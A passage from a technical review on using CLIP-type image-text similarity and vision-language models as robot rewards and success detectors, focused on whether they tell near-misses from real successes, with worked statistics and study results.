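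Success also depended on the encoder and the image. Kneeling succeeded every time with the largest CLIP-type model then available and never with three smaller ones. The success rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with a better camera position as well.

In MARVL, Zhou and colleagues applied the projection to simulated manipulation, using both the direction between two sentences and the direction from a starting image to a goal image. In recordings of successful attempts, CLIP's raw score often fell as the robot approached the goal, while the projected score rose steadily. MARVL splits each task into stages because the direct line from start to finish may not reflect progress when a necessary intermediate state looks unlike the goal.

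Across eight tasks, robots trained with MARVL learned faster than those trained with earlier similarity-based rewards. They did as well as robots trained with hand-written rewards at pressing a button and closing a window, and better at pushing and opening a door. But Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned CLIP on 500 images from the simulator, and the robots also received a reward for actual success. Without the projection, the robots learned more slowly but eventually reached about the same success rate. The projection therefore improved a useful training signal, but the experiments do not show that a frozen CLIP model could replace the success reward.

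### Opposite prompts and competing goals

The baseline can also be the opposite instruction. In experiments with delta features, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, paired "open microwave" with "close microwave" and multiplied the change in the image by the difference between the sentences:

$$r_t=\big(f(o_t)-f(o_0)\big)\cdot\big(g(\text{open})-g(\text{close})\big)$$

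This reward takes the current frame's similarity to "open" minus its similarity to "close", then subtracts the same difference for the starting frame. The subtraction cancels any constant preference for "open", so it serves the same purpose as the threshold that Kawaharazuka and colleagues tuned on example pictures. Zhu and colleagues' joint matching test uses the same quantity, but compares two photographs instead of two moments in one attempt. The reward can therefore detect a change that CLIP represents weakly but in the right direction.

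Adeniji and colleagues used such rewards only for pretraining, before the robot learned its actual task from a hand-written reward. They found the scores too noisy to serve as the task reward. Even in an expert's successful attempts, the delta score from CLIP and the scores from two video-trained models fluctuated instead of rising smoothly.

Pretraining with the CLIP score still helped a simulated arm learn to pick up a cup, but better learning after pretraining is weak evidence that a score measures progress on the task. In tests with one of the video-trained models, snippets of Shakespeare worked about as well as relevant instructions when the language score was the only pretraining reward. Relevant instructions did much better only when the reward also included a bonus for exploring new situations.

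The strongest evidence that a CLIP-type score can teach a robot to handle objects without any other reward comes from Google DeepMind. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated home to find objects, lift them and put them near other objects. CLIP's training loss applies a softmax over the captions in a batch. They instead applied it over the actual goal and other goals the agent might have been given, and computed the actual goal's share of the total. The agent received a reward of 1 when this share passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the reward depended on whether the image fitted the actual goal better than the others.

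The agents' true success rose as they earned more of this reward. The reward overstated their success somewhat, but Baumli and colleagues did not find that agents raised it at the expense of the real task during training. Larger encoders, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

The difficulty of this comparison depends on the other goals in the set. If they mostly name different objects, an agent can earn the reward by moving close enough to the correct object that it fills the view. Putting one object near another also does not require the encoder to tell left from right. The results are therefore consistent with the evidence that CLIP fails when two objects swap positions.

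### A penalty for resembling the start

*Reward-Zero* (March 2026) combines a goal in words with the starting image, and so does not need a picture of the finished task. The score rewards similarity to the goal sentence and penalises similarity to the first frame:

$$\Phi(o)=0.7\cos\big(f(o),g(l)\big)-0.3\cos\big(f(o),f(o_0)\big)$$

The researchers tested it on six successful attempts at five simulated tasks: opening a cabinet drawer (two attempts), pushing a cube, inserting a peg, stacking cubes and walking a four-legged robot to a target. They took four frames from each attempt, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The goal sentences described the finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

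The score rose on 13 of the 18 steps from one stage to the next, or 72%. Coin flips would do at least as well about 5% of the time. A slower method, in which a generative model described each frame in words, was about as accurate, with 12 steps right. The score rose at every step in only two of the six attempts.

The final frame scored higher than the first in all six attempts, but the penalty makes this easy. It penalizes similarity to the first frame, so the first frame itself always receives the largest possible penalty. If a later frame's similarity to the first is 0.95, the penalty term alone raises the score by 0.015. The similarity to the goal sentence would have to fall by more than 0.021 to cancel this gain, so closing the wrong drawer or knocking something over could also raise the score. The first step of every attempt has the same advantage, and these account for six of the 18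 steps.

The results varied with the size of the visible change. The score rose strongly as the drawer opened or the four-legged robot walked, but it varied little for inserting the peg and stacking the cubes. The peg is about 7 pixels across in the small image that CLIP receives, so it fits inside a single 32-pixel patch.

When the researchers added this score to an existing hand-written reward, training was faster and succeeded more often than with the hand-written reward alone. The experiment does not show that a robot could learn from CLIP's score by itself. The results are also weak evidence about manipulation, because the only training task they name is the walking task. Similar additions do not always help. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that adding a CLIP bonus in simulated driving reduced very high-cost episodes in the hardest setting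 but increased them in the easiest.

### Tasks the case covers

Cui and colleagues limit their method to tasks in which success visibly changes the scene and the change is not mainly one of position. Opening a microwave or a hinged door qualifies, but moving a block from one side of a bowl to the other does not, even though the block may cross much of the picture. Pushing and placing tasks have succeeded only with additional help. Zhou and colleagues' robots received a reward for actual success, and Baumli and colleagues' agents only had to put one object near another.

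The visible change also has to be large compared with other changes in the picture. The robot's arm is often the largest moving thing in view, and Cui and colleagues found that the arm disturbed the score when it covered an object. They suggest removing the arm from the images with editing software. Averaging over several goal pictures or camera angles also makes the score less noisy.

The case for using the score to rank frames is stronger than for using it to decide when to stop. In simulated furniture assembly, Cui and colleagues compared each frame with pictures of several intermediate goals, but the scores did not show clearly when the robot had completed each step. Some of this uncertainty is acceptable when the score is used as a reward, especially alongside a separate signal for success, but not when the robot stops as soon as the score passes a threshold.

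Drawers are a borderline case. *Reward-Zero* found that the score rose strongly in simulation, with a fixed camera and the starting frame available. In Cui and colleagues' hand-held videos of drawers, only 46% of CLIP's top frames met the goal, compared with 99% for ResNet50 and 94% for MoCo. An open drawer is clearly visible in both settings, so whether CLIP's score detects it seems to depend on the camera and the choice of baseline.

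## The argument that near-misses score almost as high as successes

A near-miss is a final state that looks much like success but fails the task, such as a gripper closed beside a cup or a drawer that stops a centimetre short. Critics of similarity scores argue that an encoder scores such states nearly as high as real successes, because the picture contains the same objects in almost the same places. The score may rise as a drawer opens and still not show whether the drawer is open far enough. A robot that uses the score to decide when to stop would then stop too early, and a robot trained on it could learn to produce near-misses.

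### Two objects that move closer together

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, tested the plain CLIP score on a simple goal and a spatial one. With the goal "inverted pendulum", the score rose as the pendulum approached upright from either side. A controller trained on this score learned to balance a double pendulum slightly better than one trained on the simulator's own reward, perhaps because that reward was not tuned for learning from images.

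The spatial goal was "yellow object close to a blue object". The score rose as the blue object approached the yellow one, then dipped in the image where they were closest. In this series a near-miss scored higher than the success, so a robot that maximised the score would stop just short of the goal. One series is weak evidence, but the researchers saw many similar cases, and the plain score failed as a reward on all three of their manipulation tasks: pushing one puck close to another, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one.

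Mahmoudieh and colleagues concluded that CLIP identifies the objects but not their spatial relations, so they used it only to find the objects. They applied Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most raise a given score, to phrases such as "yellow block". The hottest point served as the block's position. Simple rules then turned positions into captions:

| Caption | Rule |
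|---|---|
| A on the left of B | A's horizontal coordinate is smaller |
| A on top of B | The two are nearly aligned horizontally, and A is above B by less than a set limit |
| A close to B | The distance between them is below a set limit |
| A inside B | The distance between them is below a much smaller limit |

A second camera at the side supplied the coordinates for "in front of" and "behind", and a camera tilted down by 45 degrees supplied those for "close to" and "inside". The researchers used these coordinates to caption pictures of randomly placed arms and objects, then trained a new pair of encoders on the captioned pictures with CLIP's contrastive loss. The reward was 1 if the goal sentence scored higher than the alternative sentences and 0 otherwise. This binary reward worked better than the raw score.

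Robots trained on this reward did as well on all three tasks as robots whose reward used the true positions and robots trained with a classifier that had learned from pictures of the finished task. In another test, one controller learned from recordings of 18 such tasks and then attempted 18 new ones with a blue block it had never seen. It kept the blocks in the right arrangement for an average of 22 out of 100 time steps on the new tasks, compared with 30 on the familiar ones. A controller that received no instruction averaged 15.

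The new reward still compares one image vector with one text vector, so the study is further evidence that this design can represent relations when the training captions state them. However, the conditions were favourable, with a few objects of different colours, movement in a plane, and training pictures from the same simulated scene. The method requires the objects' names in advance, and Mahmoudieh and colleagues leave the states of objects, such as a closed door, to future work. The heat map comes from a layer that divides a standard 224-pixel image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. This grid is fine enough to show which block is on the right, but too coarse to measure the last centimetre of a drawer's movement.

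### The last centimetre in pixels

CLIP ViT-B/32 also takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which it divides into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The 2 cm peg in *Reward-Zero*'s test is about 7 pixels wide in this image, so each patch covers a square about 9 cm on a side. The peg, the rim of the hole and the gap between them can therefore all fall within one patch.

Suppose a camera views a 30 cm wide drawer from above, at the same scale. Opening the drawer the last centimetre changes a strip of about 105 by 3.5 pixels, or 0.7% of the picture. A robot arm 10 cm wide that reaches 40 cm into view covers about 10% of the picture. Moving the arm one centimetre sideways changes a strip along each edge, about 980 pixels in total, more than twice as many as the drawer changes. A missed grasp can be even harder to detect, because the fingers may hide the space where the object should be.

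A patch's feature depends on all the pixels in the patch, so it can preserve a change inside the patch. But the change can be lost when the encoder combines the patches. If the encoder simply averaged the 49 patch features, a change in one would shrink by a factor of 49. Attention can give some patches more weight, but the image encoder runs without the goal sentence, so it can't use the instruction's mention of the drawer to give the drawer's edge more weight.

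*Reward-Zero* reports noisier scores when objects are small or partly hidden, and recommends an encoder with 16-pixel patches for such tasks. Smaller patches keep nearby details separate for longer, but the peg is still 7 pixels wide. Cropping the image around the gripper would give the peg more pixels, but Cui and colleagues found that their scores were sensitive to how they cropped the images, so the crop would have to stay the same throughout.

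Even if the change reaches the embedding, it may not affect the score. As with counts, the effect depends on how closely *d*, the change in the image embedding, aligns with *v*, the embedding of the goal sentence. Suppose *d* has a length of 0.02 over the last centimetre. Mirroring an entire photograph moves the embedding by only about 0.1 in Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests, so 0.02 is not obviously too small. If *d* pointed in a direction unrelated to the sentence, its cosine with *v* would typically be about 0.04 in CLIP's 512 dimensions, and the score would change by less than 0.001, which a small movement of the arm could easily outweigh.

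### Drawers and doors in practice

These calculations show why near-misses could be hard to detect, but not how CLIP scores them. No published study seems to have compared CLIP's scores for missed and successful grasps, or for drawers that stop just short of the goal and drawers that reach it. The closest evidence comes from tracking a drawer through a successful attempt and from comparing fully open doors with closed ones.

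The evidence on partly open drawers is mixed. *Reward-Zero* found that the score rose strongly over four frames as a simulated drawer opened. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) found CLIP's scores generally noisy during expert attempts at three simulated tasks, including opening a drawer. Both findings can be true because a score can rise over the whole movement and still fluctuate from frame to frame. For a robot to stop at the right point, these fluctuations must be smaller than the change in score over the last centimetre.

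*LIV* (2023) presents a contrastive encoder designed for robot rewards and reports that CLIP's scores were much noisier than LIV's on the same robot videos. LIV also failed on some videos, possibly because their camera angles, robots or commands differed from those in its training data. *CLIP feature-based randomized control using images and text for multiple tasks* (2024) compares the change between consecutive images, rather than single frames, with an instruction and its opposite, because one image does not easily show whether something is opening or closing.

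Even fully open and fully closed doors can be hard to tell apart. With equally weighted captions and a threshold tuned on 20 pictures, Kawaharazuka and colleagues classified new pictures of a lift door with 100% accuracy, a refrigerator with 85%, and room and cabinet doors with 80%. For a microwave and a glass door, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. The best of three methods for tuning the caption weights raised both to 90%. Without that tuning, there is little reason to expect better accuracy on a door left slightly ajar.

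### Rewording the goal

The score also depends on the wording of the goal. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) ranked about a million video frames with seven CLIP-type encoders, using 190 queries from a video-search evaluation. They then reworded the queries and compared the new rankings with the originals.

Paraphrases and synonyms meant to preserve a query's meaning greatly changed the top results. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords also had a large effect. Shuffling the remaining words mattered less, as expected from an encoder that makes little use of word order. Even adding a full stop changed some rankings. On a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (no agreement), the baseline estimate of the change was 0.57. An encoder that processes text with a large language model was somewhat less affected by paraphrases.

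The highest-ranked of a million frames probably have very similar scores, so a slight change in the query can easily reorder them. The same may be true of frames from a robot's fixed camera, which are also very similar, although Tran and Rossetto did not test robots. If the goal sentence stays the same throughout training, its wording adds no noise from one frame to the next, but it can still affect which frame scores highest.

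### A threshold that accepts almost everything

Suppose that near-misses score on average 0.2 standard deviations below successes, and that both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread. The figure of 0.2 is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it. If *D* is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, a random success outscores a random near-miss with probability

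$$\Phi\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(0.14)\approx 56\%$$

A threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the average success score accepts 90% of successes. If near-misses average 0.2 standard deviations below successes, it also accepts Φ(1.28 − 0.2), or 86%, of near-misses. If a robot makes 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed and 90 are near-misses, the threshold accepts 9 successes and about 77 near-misses. About one in ten accepted attempts is a success, which is about the same proportion as among all attempts.

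A stricter threshold hardly helps. One that accepts only the highest-scoring tenth of successes still accepts about 7% of near-misses, so the accepted attempts are one success and six near-misses. The next table keeps the threshold that accepts 90% of successes and varies the gap.

| Gap in standard deviations | Random pair ranked correctly | Near-misses accepted | Accepted attempts that are real |
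|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 86% | 10% |
| 1 | 76% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% | 30% |
| 3 | 98% | 4% | 70% |

A score can rank the success above the near-miss in 92% of pairs even when most of the attempts it accepts are failures. Averaging the score over several frames would widen the gap between successes and near-misses, relative to the spread, if the frames' errors were independent. Raising the gap from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations would then take 100 frames. But frames from the end of one attempt usually share the same arm position and lighting, so their errors are not independent.

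Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that rejected all 100 attempts would be 90% accurate. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) recommends measuring the share of failures a detector catches among attempts already recorded as successes. In the example with a gap of 0.2, the threshold catches 14% of the near-misses.

Easy failures can also hide the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CriticHack* that a score's accuracy at ranking successes above failures is an average over the kinds of failure. If a quarter of the failures are near-misses that the score ranks correctly 56% of the time, and it ranks the rest correctly 95% of the time, its overall accuracy is 85%.

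### False rewards in games

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), Huang, Liu and colleagues studied how false positives affect a learner. They used three games: *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must find keys and avoid traps; Minigrid, a grid world; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play, then used it to reward a learner when its recent behaviour matched the current instruction.

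First they altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that the recording no longer fulfilled the instruction. They played recordings backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction. They also joined two tasks, then reversed their order or removed one of them in either the recording or the instruction. For example, they might pair a recording of someone picking up a tool with an instruction to pick up the tool and then fix a machine. The altered pairs still received high similarity scores, even though training had included pairs like them as hard negatives.

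Learners given these scores as an extra reward did worse than learners given only the game's own reward. The table gives results for the version that scores single frames. Its measure is based on how often the learner completes each subtask, and higher is better. The exploration bonus rewards a learner for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
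| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With one-time binary reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With binary reward and frequency penalty | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| With binary reward, frequency penalty and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, learners collected rewards over large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. The fine-tuned encoder had seemed reliable before training. On held-out recordings from Crafter, about 98% of the pairs it accepted were correct, but those recordings showed expert play, and a learner gets into many situations that an expert avoids.

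To separate the effect of false positives from other problems, Huang and colleagues also used simulated rewards based on the player's true position. In a three-room version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learner with only an exploration bonus, and no reward for following instructions, reached the exit in every run. Its success rate fell to 73% when it also received small rewards for coming near each target without reaching it, which closely resembles rewarding near-misses. The rate fell to 17% when it could collect rewards for later steps without completing the earlier ones.

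In a separate test, the researchers either removed some correct rewards or added small, one-time false ones, and the false rewards lowered the final score more. The comparison isn't quite even, because they removed rewards from a percentage of the rewarded states but added false ones to a percentage of the whole map, which may be many more places.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a missed reward leaves the learner to explore as it would have done anyway, while a false reward encourages it to return to the wrong place. The mathematical analysis supports this only in part. It bounds the bias when extra rewards never overestimate the value of a state and gives no comparable bound when they do, but the lack of a bound does not prove that false positives always do more harm. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) argued more directly that rewards for partly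 correct behaviour slow learning, but the 2024 paper marks a version of its proof as deprecated after a reviewer found problems with it.

The proposed remedy is a reward that the learner can receive only once per instruction, and only if the similarity *s* passes a threshold *q*. A further term reduces the reward for instructions that the encoder frequently judges complete:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[s\ge q]-p,\;0\big)$$

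Here **1**[*s* ≥ *q*] is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction reached the threshold. If "climb the ladder" reached it in 80% of steps, its reward falls from 1 to 0.2.

The researchers set *q* so that about 90% of correct pairs pass, as in the worked example above. If near-misses scored only 0.2 standard deviations lower, 86% of them would pass too. The remedy therefore does not make the encoder better at recognising success, but it does limit how much reward a learner can get from one mistake. The learner can no longer collect a small reward at every step by staying near the goal.

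The binary reward with the frequency penalty tripled the score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter, where players have to repeat actions such as drinking water. Adding it to the exploration bonus clearly beat the bonus alone only in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Crafter is weak evidence about false positives anyway, because following a fixed list of instructions was a poor strategy there.

All three games have simple or cartoon-like graphics, unlike most of CLIP's training pictures, and their tasks involve long sequences of steps. Closing a drawer with a robot arm is a shorter task, and the scene looks more like those pictures, so the amount of harm may be different. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rewards for partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration. A robot that has never touched the drawer may well benefit from a reward for opening it halfway, as long as full success earns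 a clearly larger reward.

### How training finds the errors

A learner does more of whatever scores well, whether the score is right or not. Luo and colleagues describe this with a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the starting behaviour. Let π₀(*a*) be the probability of an attempt *a* before training, *r*(*a*) its score, and β the strength of the penalty. The best behaviour under this objective has the probabilities

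$$\pi(a)\propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 5% of a robot's attempts succeed, 15% are near-misses and 80% are clear failures, with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0. With β at 0.5, training raises successes to about 18% and near-misses to about 44%. Every success scores higher than every near-miss, but near-misses still increase by 29 percentage points because they replace clear failures, which score much lower. Someone who monitored only the success rate would see it more than triple and would miss the increase in near-misses.

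The scores of successes and near-misses overlap, and the highest-scoring attempts may be near-misses that happen to look good. More training is therefore not certain to favour successes, as it eventually would if every success outscored every near-miss. If the average gap is 0.2 standard deviations, turning an average near-miss into a success raises the score by only that much on average, while a more favourable arm position might raise it by a whole standard deviation. The learner then gains more by changing the arm's position than by finishing the task. Random camera noise is less of a problem, because the robot cannot control it and it averages out over many attempts.

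Luo and colleagues observed a severe case with LIV's score. A simulated robot had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a blue cube nearby as a decoy. Their method kept the robot's controller fixed and trained only a small program that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which makes the controller act differently. They trained four runs on LIV's score and four on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The table gives results out of 64 test attempts per run.

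| Run | Successes before training | Successes after training on LIV's score | Successes after training on true completion | Decoy stacked, before and after training on LIV's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 63 | 21 → 46 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 57 | 18 → 42 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 55 | 18 → 53 |
| 4 | 22 | 5 | 51 | 15 → 36 |

Training on LIV's score raised the average cosine by less than 0.01 in every run, and most of the successes disappeared. Training on true completion lowered the cosine in every run. The robot could evidently learn the task, but the score rewarded the wrong result. The experiment shows that a very small error in a contrastive score can mislead a learner when the error consistently favours one kind of failure. It does not show how often CLIP would reward missed grasps, because LIV is a different model and stacking the decoy is a different error from missing a grasp by a centimetre.

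By contrast, Baumli and colleagues' agents did not raise their CLIP-type reward at the expense of the real task. Their binary reward or their simpler tasks may explain the difference, but no experiment has tested the two separately.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that a researcher can run before training. The robot makes some attempts with its initial controller, and a person or simulator labels the outcomes. The researcher then compares the average score of the failures that concern them with that of the attempts those failures could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one full training run. Running it on missed grasps and partly open drawers would also provide the measurements missing for CLIP.

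## Do other scorers tell success from near-success?

Some other scorers detect missed grasps and unfinished tasks fairly well, so the trouble with near-misses is not entirely due to judging success from images. The better scorers keep the patch features, process the instruction together with the images, or compare the scene before and after the action. They still accept some failures, especially when the robot puts the right object in the wrong place. Researchers have rarely run CLIP's similarity score on the same attempts, so how much better these scorers are than CLIP is mostly unknown.

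### Distances over patch features

If pooling loses the arrangement of objects, one remedy is to skip it and compare the patch features directly. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner that does this. It encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal with DINOv2, the encoder that learns from images alone. A second network predicts how the patch features will change under many possible sequences of actions, and the planner picks the sequence that ends nearest the goal. With *p*ⱼ for the predicted feature of patch *j* and *p*ⱼ\* for the same patch in the goal picture, the distance is, up to a constant factor,

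$$C=\sum_{j}\|p_j-p_j^{*}\|^2$$

Suppose a patch showing the block has the feature *a*, a patch showing the bowl has the feature *b*, and the two objects have swapped places relative to the goal picture. One patch then differs from the goal by *a* − *b* and the other by *b* − *a*, so *C* is 2‖*a* − *b*‖². The plain average of the patches is the same in both pictures, so the distance between the averages is zero.

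The researchers ran the same planner with patch features and with a single DINO vector for the whole image. The first four rows of the table give success rates over 50 pairs of starting states and goals. The last two rows give the remaining distance from the goal shape, where lower is better.

| Task | One vector per image | Patch features |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 96% | 98% |
| Getting past a wall | 58% | 96% |
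| Reaching with a robot arm | 60% | 92% |
| Pushing an object across a table | 44% | 90% |
| Arranging a rope | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Gathering particles into a square | 0.79 | 0.26 |

The gap is largest where an object's exact position matters, which fits the evidence that pooling discards positions. But each version also had to predict future features of its own kind, so the single vector may have done worse because it was harder to predict, not because it gave a worse measure of distance to the goal. With object shapes new to the planner, success at pushing fell to 34% with patch features and 18% with one vector.

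DINOv2 encodes only images, so the planner needs a picture of the finished scene, and these results do not apply to goals given in words. Scoring a sentence against image patches requires a model that also encodes text, such as the CLIP model used in the position-weighted repair.

A patch distance can also be a poor guide to progress. If each feature depended only on its own patch, the distance would be the same whether a block was one patch from its goal or ten. Real features include some information about their surroundings, which reduces this problem. The arm also adds to the distance, and it covers many more patches than the last centimetre of a drawer's movement. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) makes the general point that visual similarity may not be the right measure of distance to a goal, and learns a separate cost while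 keeping the encoder fixed.

Comparing two sets of patch features takes little computation, but planning with them takes a lot. *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026) calculates how much for a planner based on DINO-WM at its standard settings. The planner tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and predicts six steps ahead. With 256 patches per image, each planning step requires about 14 million patch predictions, compared with 54,000 predictions if each image were represented by one vector.

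### Asking a model whether the task is done

A generative vision-language model processes the image and the question together, so the question can affect which details the model uses. Ukai and Kurita built STATUS Bench to test whether such models can tell similar states apart. It has 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos, with descriptions such as "a slightly opened door" and "a fully opened door". For each pair, the model picks the right description for each image, the right image for each description, and the right account of the change from four options. Random guessing gets all five answers right for 1.56% of pairs (0.5⁴ × 0.25).

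The second task is closest to goal scoring because it keeps the description fixed and compares images. The table gives the share of pairs for which the model chose the right image for both descriptions, split by whether the images differed slightly or significantly.

| Model | All five answers right | Images right, slight difference | Images right, significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.56% | 25% | 25% |
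| NVILA | 0.25% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.25% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.74% | 14.7% | 24.7% |
| InternVL2.5 | 1.24% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.98% | 5.7% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.45% | 19.1% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.19% | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 10.89% | 29.9% | 63.6% |

All six openly available models except Qwen2.5-VL scored close to or below chance on the full test. On the 157 pairs with slight differences, even GPT-4o's score of 29.9% is within the range expected from guessing. The generative models of early 2025 therefore had difficulty with near-misses as well.

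Much of the failure came from how the model chose its final answer, rather than from the image features. In 93% of the wrong predictions, the model gave the same letter for both images of a pair. Ukai and Kurita compared the probabilities behind the letters and gave "A" to whichever image made "A" more likely. This got 73.8% of pairs right. Chance under this rule is 50% rather than 25%, because the rule forces the two answers to differ, as joint matching does for CLIP.

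### A stricter threshold

A robot developer can use those probabilities directly. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to pick out successful attempts from videos that a learned simulator had generated. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on labelled attempts because it was not accurate enough without that. The tasks included stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping peanuts into a bowl.

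When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 attempts that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model accepted 8 of the 18 failures and 15 of the 22 successes, so about a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. The researchers then counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced the false positives. A stricter threshold can't recover the seven successes that the model had already rejected, and may reject more. Missing some successes matters little when a simulator can produce hundreds of further attempts, but a robot that stops only on a "yes" would often carry on after finishing.

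*TOPReward* (2026) also takes its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It reports that, on 279 real attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 93.9% with an 8-billion-parameter version. Neither model was trained on success labels. Robometer-4B, a reward model trained on robot videos (*Robometer*, 2026), reached 93.0%. These figures measure how well the scores rank successes above failures, not how many failures a given threshold would accept.

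### Rewording the instruction

In Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, the remedy is a better question. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few successful demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible point. This gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. One model judges the clips, and another rewrites the instruction after studying the errors. The method keeps a new version if it raises

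$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

Because the second term has a small weight, the search prioritizes removing false positives. For a task in which a robot puts a can into a container, the final instruction requires the can to be seated in a compartment and the gripper to have released it and stopped moving.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
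|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

With the original wording, the model was more likely to accept an unfinished attempt at the round-nut task than a finished one. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a robot on the model's outputs at every step, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task. The false-positive rate of 5% did great harm because true rewards were even rarer.

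The zeros in the table come from the same demonstrations that the method used to choose the wording, so new attempts may produce more errors. The unfinished clips all come from attempts that later succeeded, so they include a can still in the gripper but not a can dropped beside the container.

Training results are better evidence that the rewording helps. In simulated tasks, it raised the trained robots' success by up to 40% over the original wording. A real arm learning to put a lid on a pot did about as well as one trained with a hand-defined success test. But some of the chosen instructions are odd. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because that suits how the model processes the picture. A change of camera could make such wording useless.

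These experiments also included RoboCLIP, a similarity score that compares one vector for a demonstration video with one for the robot's attempt. Robots trained on it learned none of the four tasks, while the original yes-or-no model produced some success on a few. Despite its name, the version that Gumbsch and colleagues used encodes video with S3D, not CLIP. RoboReward, a generative model that its developers fine-tuned on robot videos, also failed on all four tasks, so the single vector may not be the reason RoboCLIP failed.

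### The current frontier models

The strongest models have improved since STATUS Bench, although nobody seems to have published their scores on it. The best available evidence is from *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), which tested several of them as success detectors on videos of real robots, giving them the instruction and four frames of each attempt. Chen also fine-tuned an open model, RoboJev-27B, which received ten frames and, where available, the last frame from other cameras.

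The first two columns of results give balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The last column gives ordinary accuracy on videos shared by hobbyists and other users.

| Model | One type of robot, mostly familiar tasks | Other labs and robots | Shared videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
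| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| RoboJev's starting model, ten frames | 88.1% | 79.4% | – |
| Robometer-4B, whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | – |

The "familiar" tasks were familiar only to RoboJev, which had trained on other attempts at most of them. Its lead over the frontier models is small, and the comparison is uneven because RoboJev received more images. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also supplied some of its training labels. Both GPT models reached 96.3% and RoboJev 92.5% on 80 attempts at two tasks that RoboJev had not trained on, putting a ring on a peg and unclipping a cable.

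If a detector makes errors at the same rate on successes and failures, then at 93% accuracy it would accept about 9 successes and 6 failures in the earlier example of 100 attempts with 10 successes. Roughly 60% of the accepted attempts would be successes. At 78% accuracy it would accept about 8 successes and 20 failures, and the share would fall to 28%. Chen does not report results by type of failure, so accuracy on near-misses alone could be lower.

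Changing the test set affects results as much as changing the model. Robometer-4B ranked a success above a failure 93% of the time in TOPReward's test but 78% on Chen's first set. Results for a similarity score in one study therefore can't be compared with results for a detector in another.

Part of the difficulty comes from judging success from images. The person who labelled 200 of the shared videos could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded, and Chen left these out of the accuracy figures. Judging is harder still with only the final frame from each camera. On data from other labs and robots, RoboJev ranked a success above a failure 78% of the time with those frames alone, compared with 89% with the full set. A goal score that compares one frame with a sentence is limited in the same way, whichever encoder it uses.

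### Training on failures

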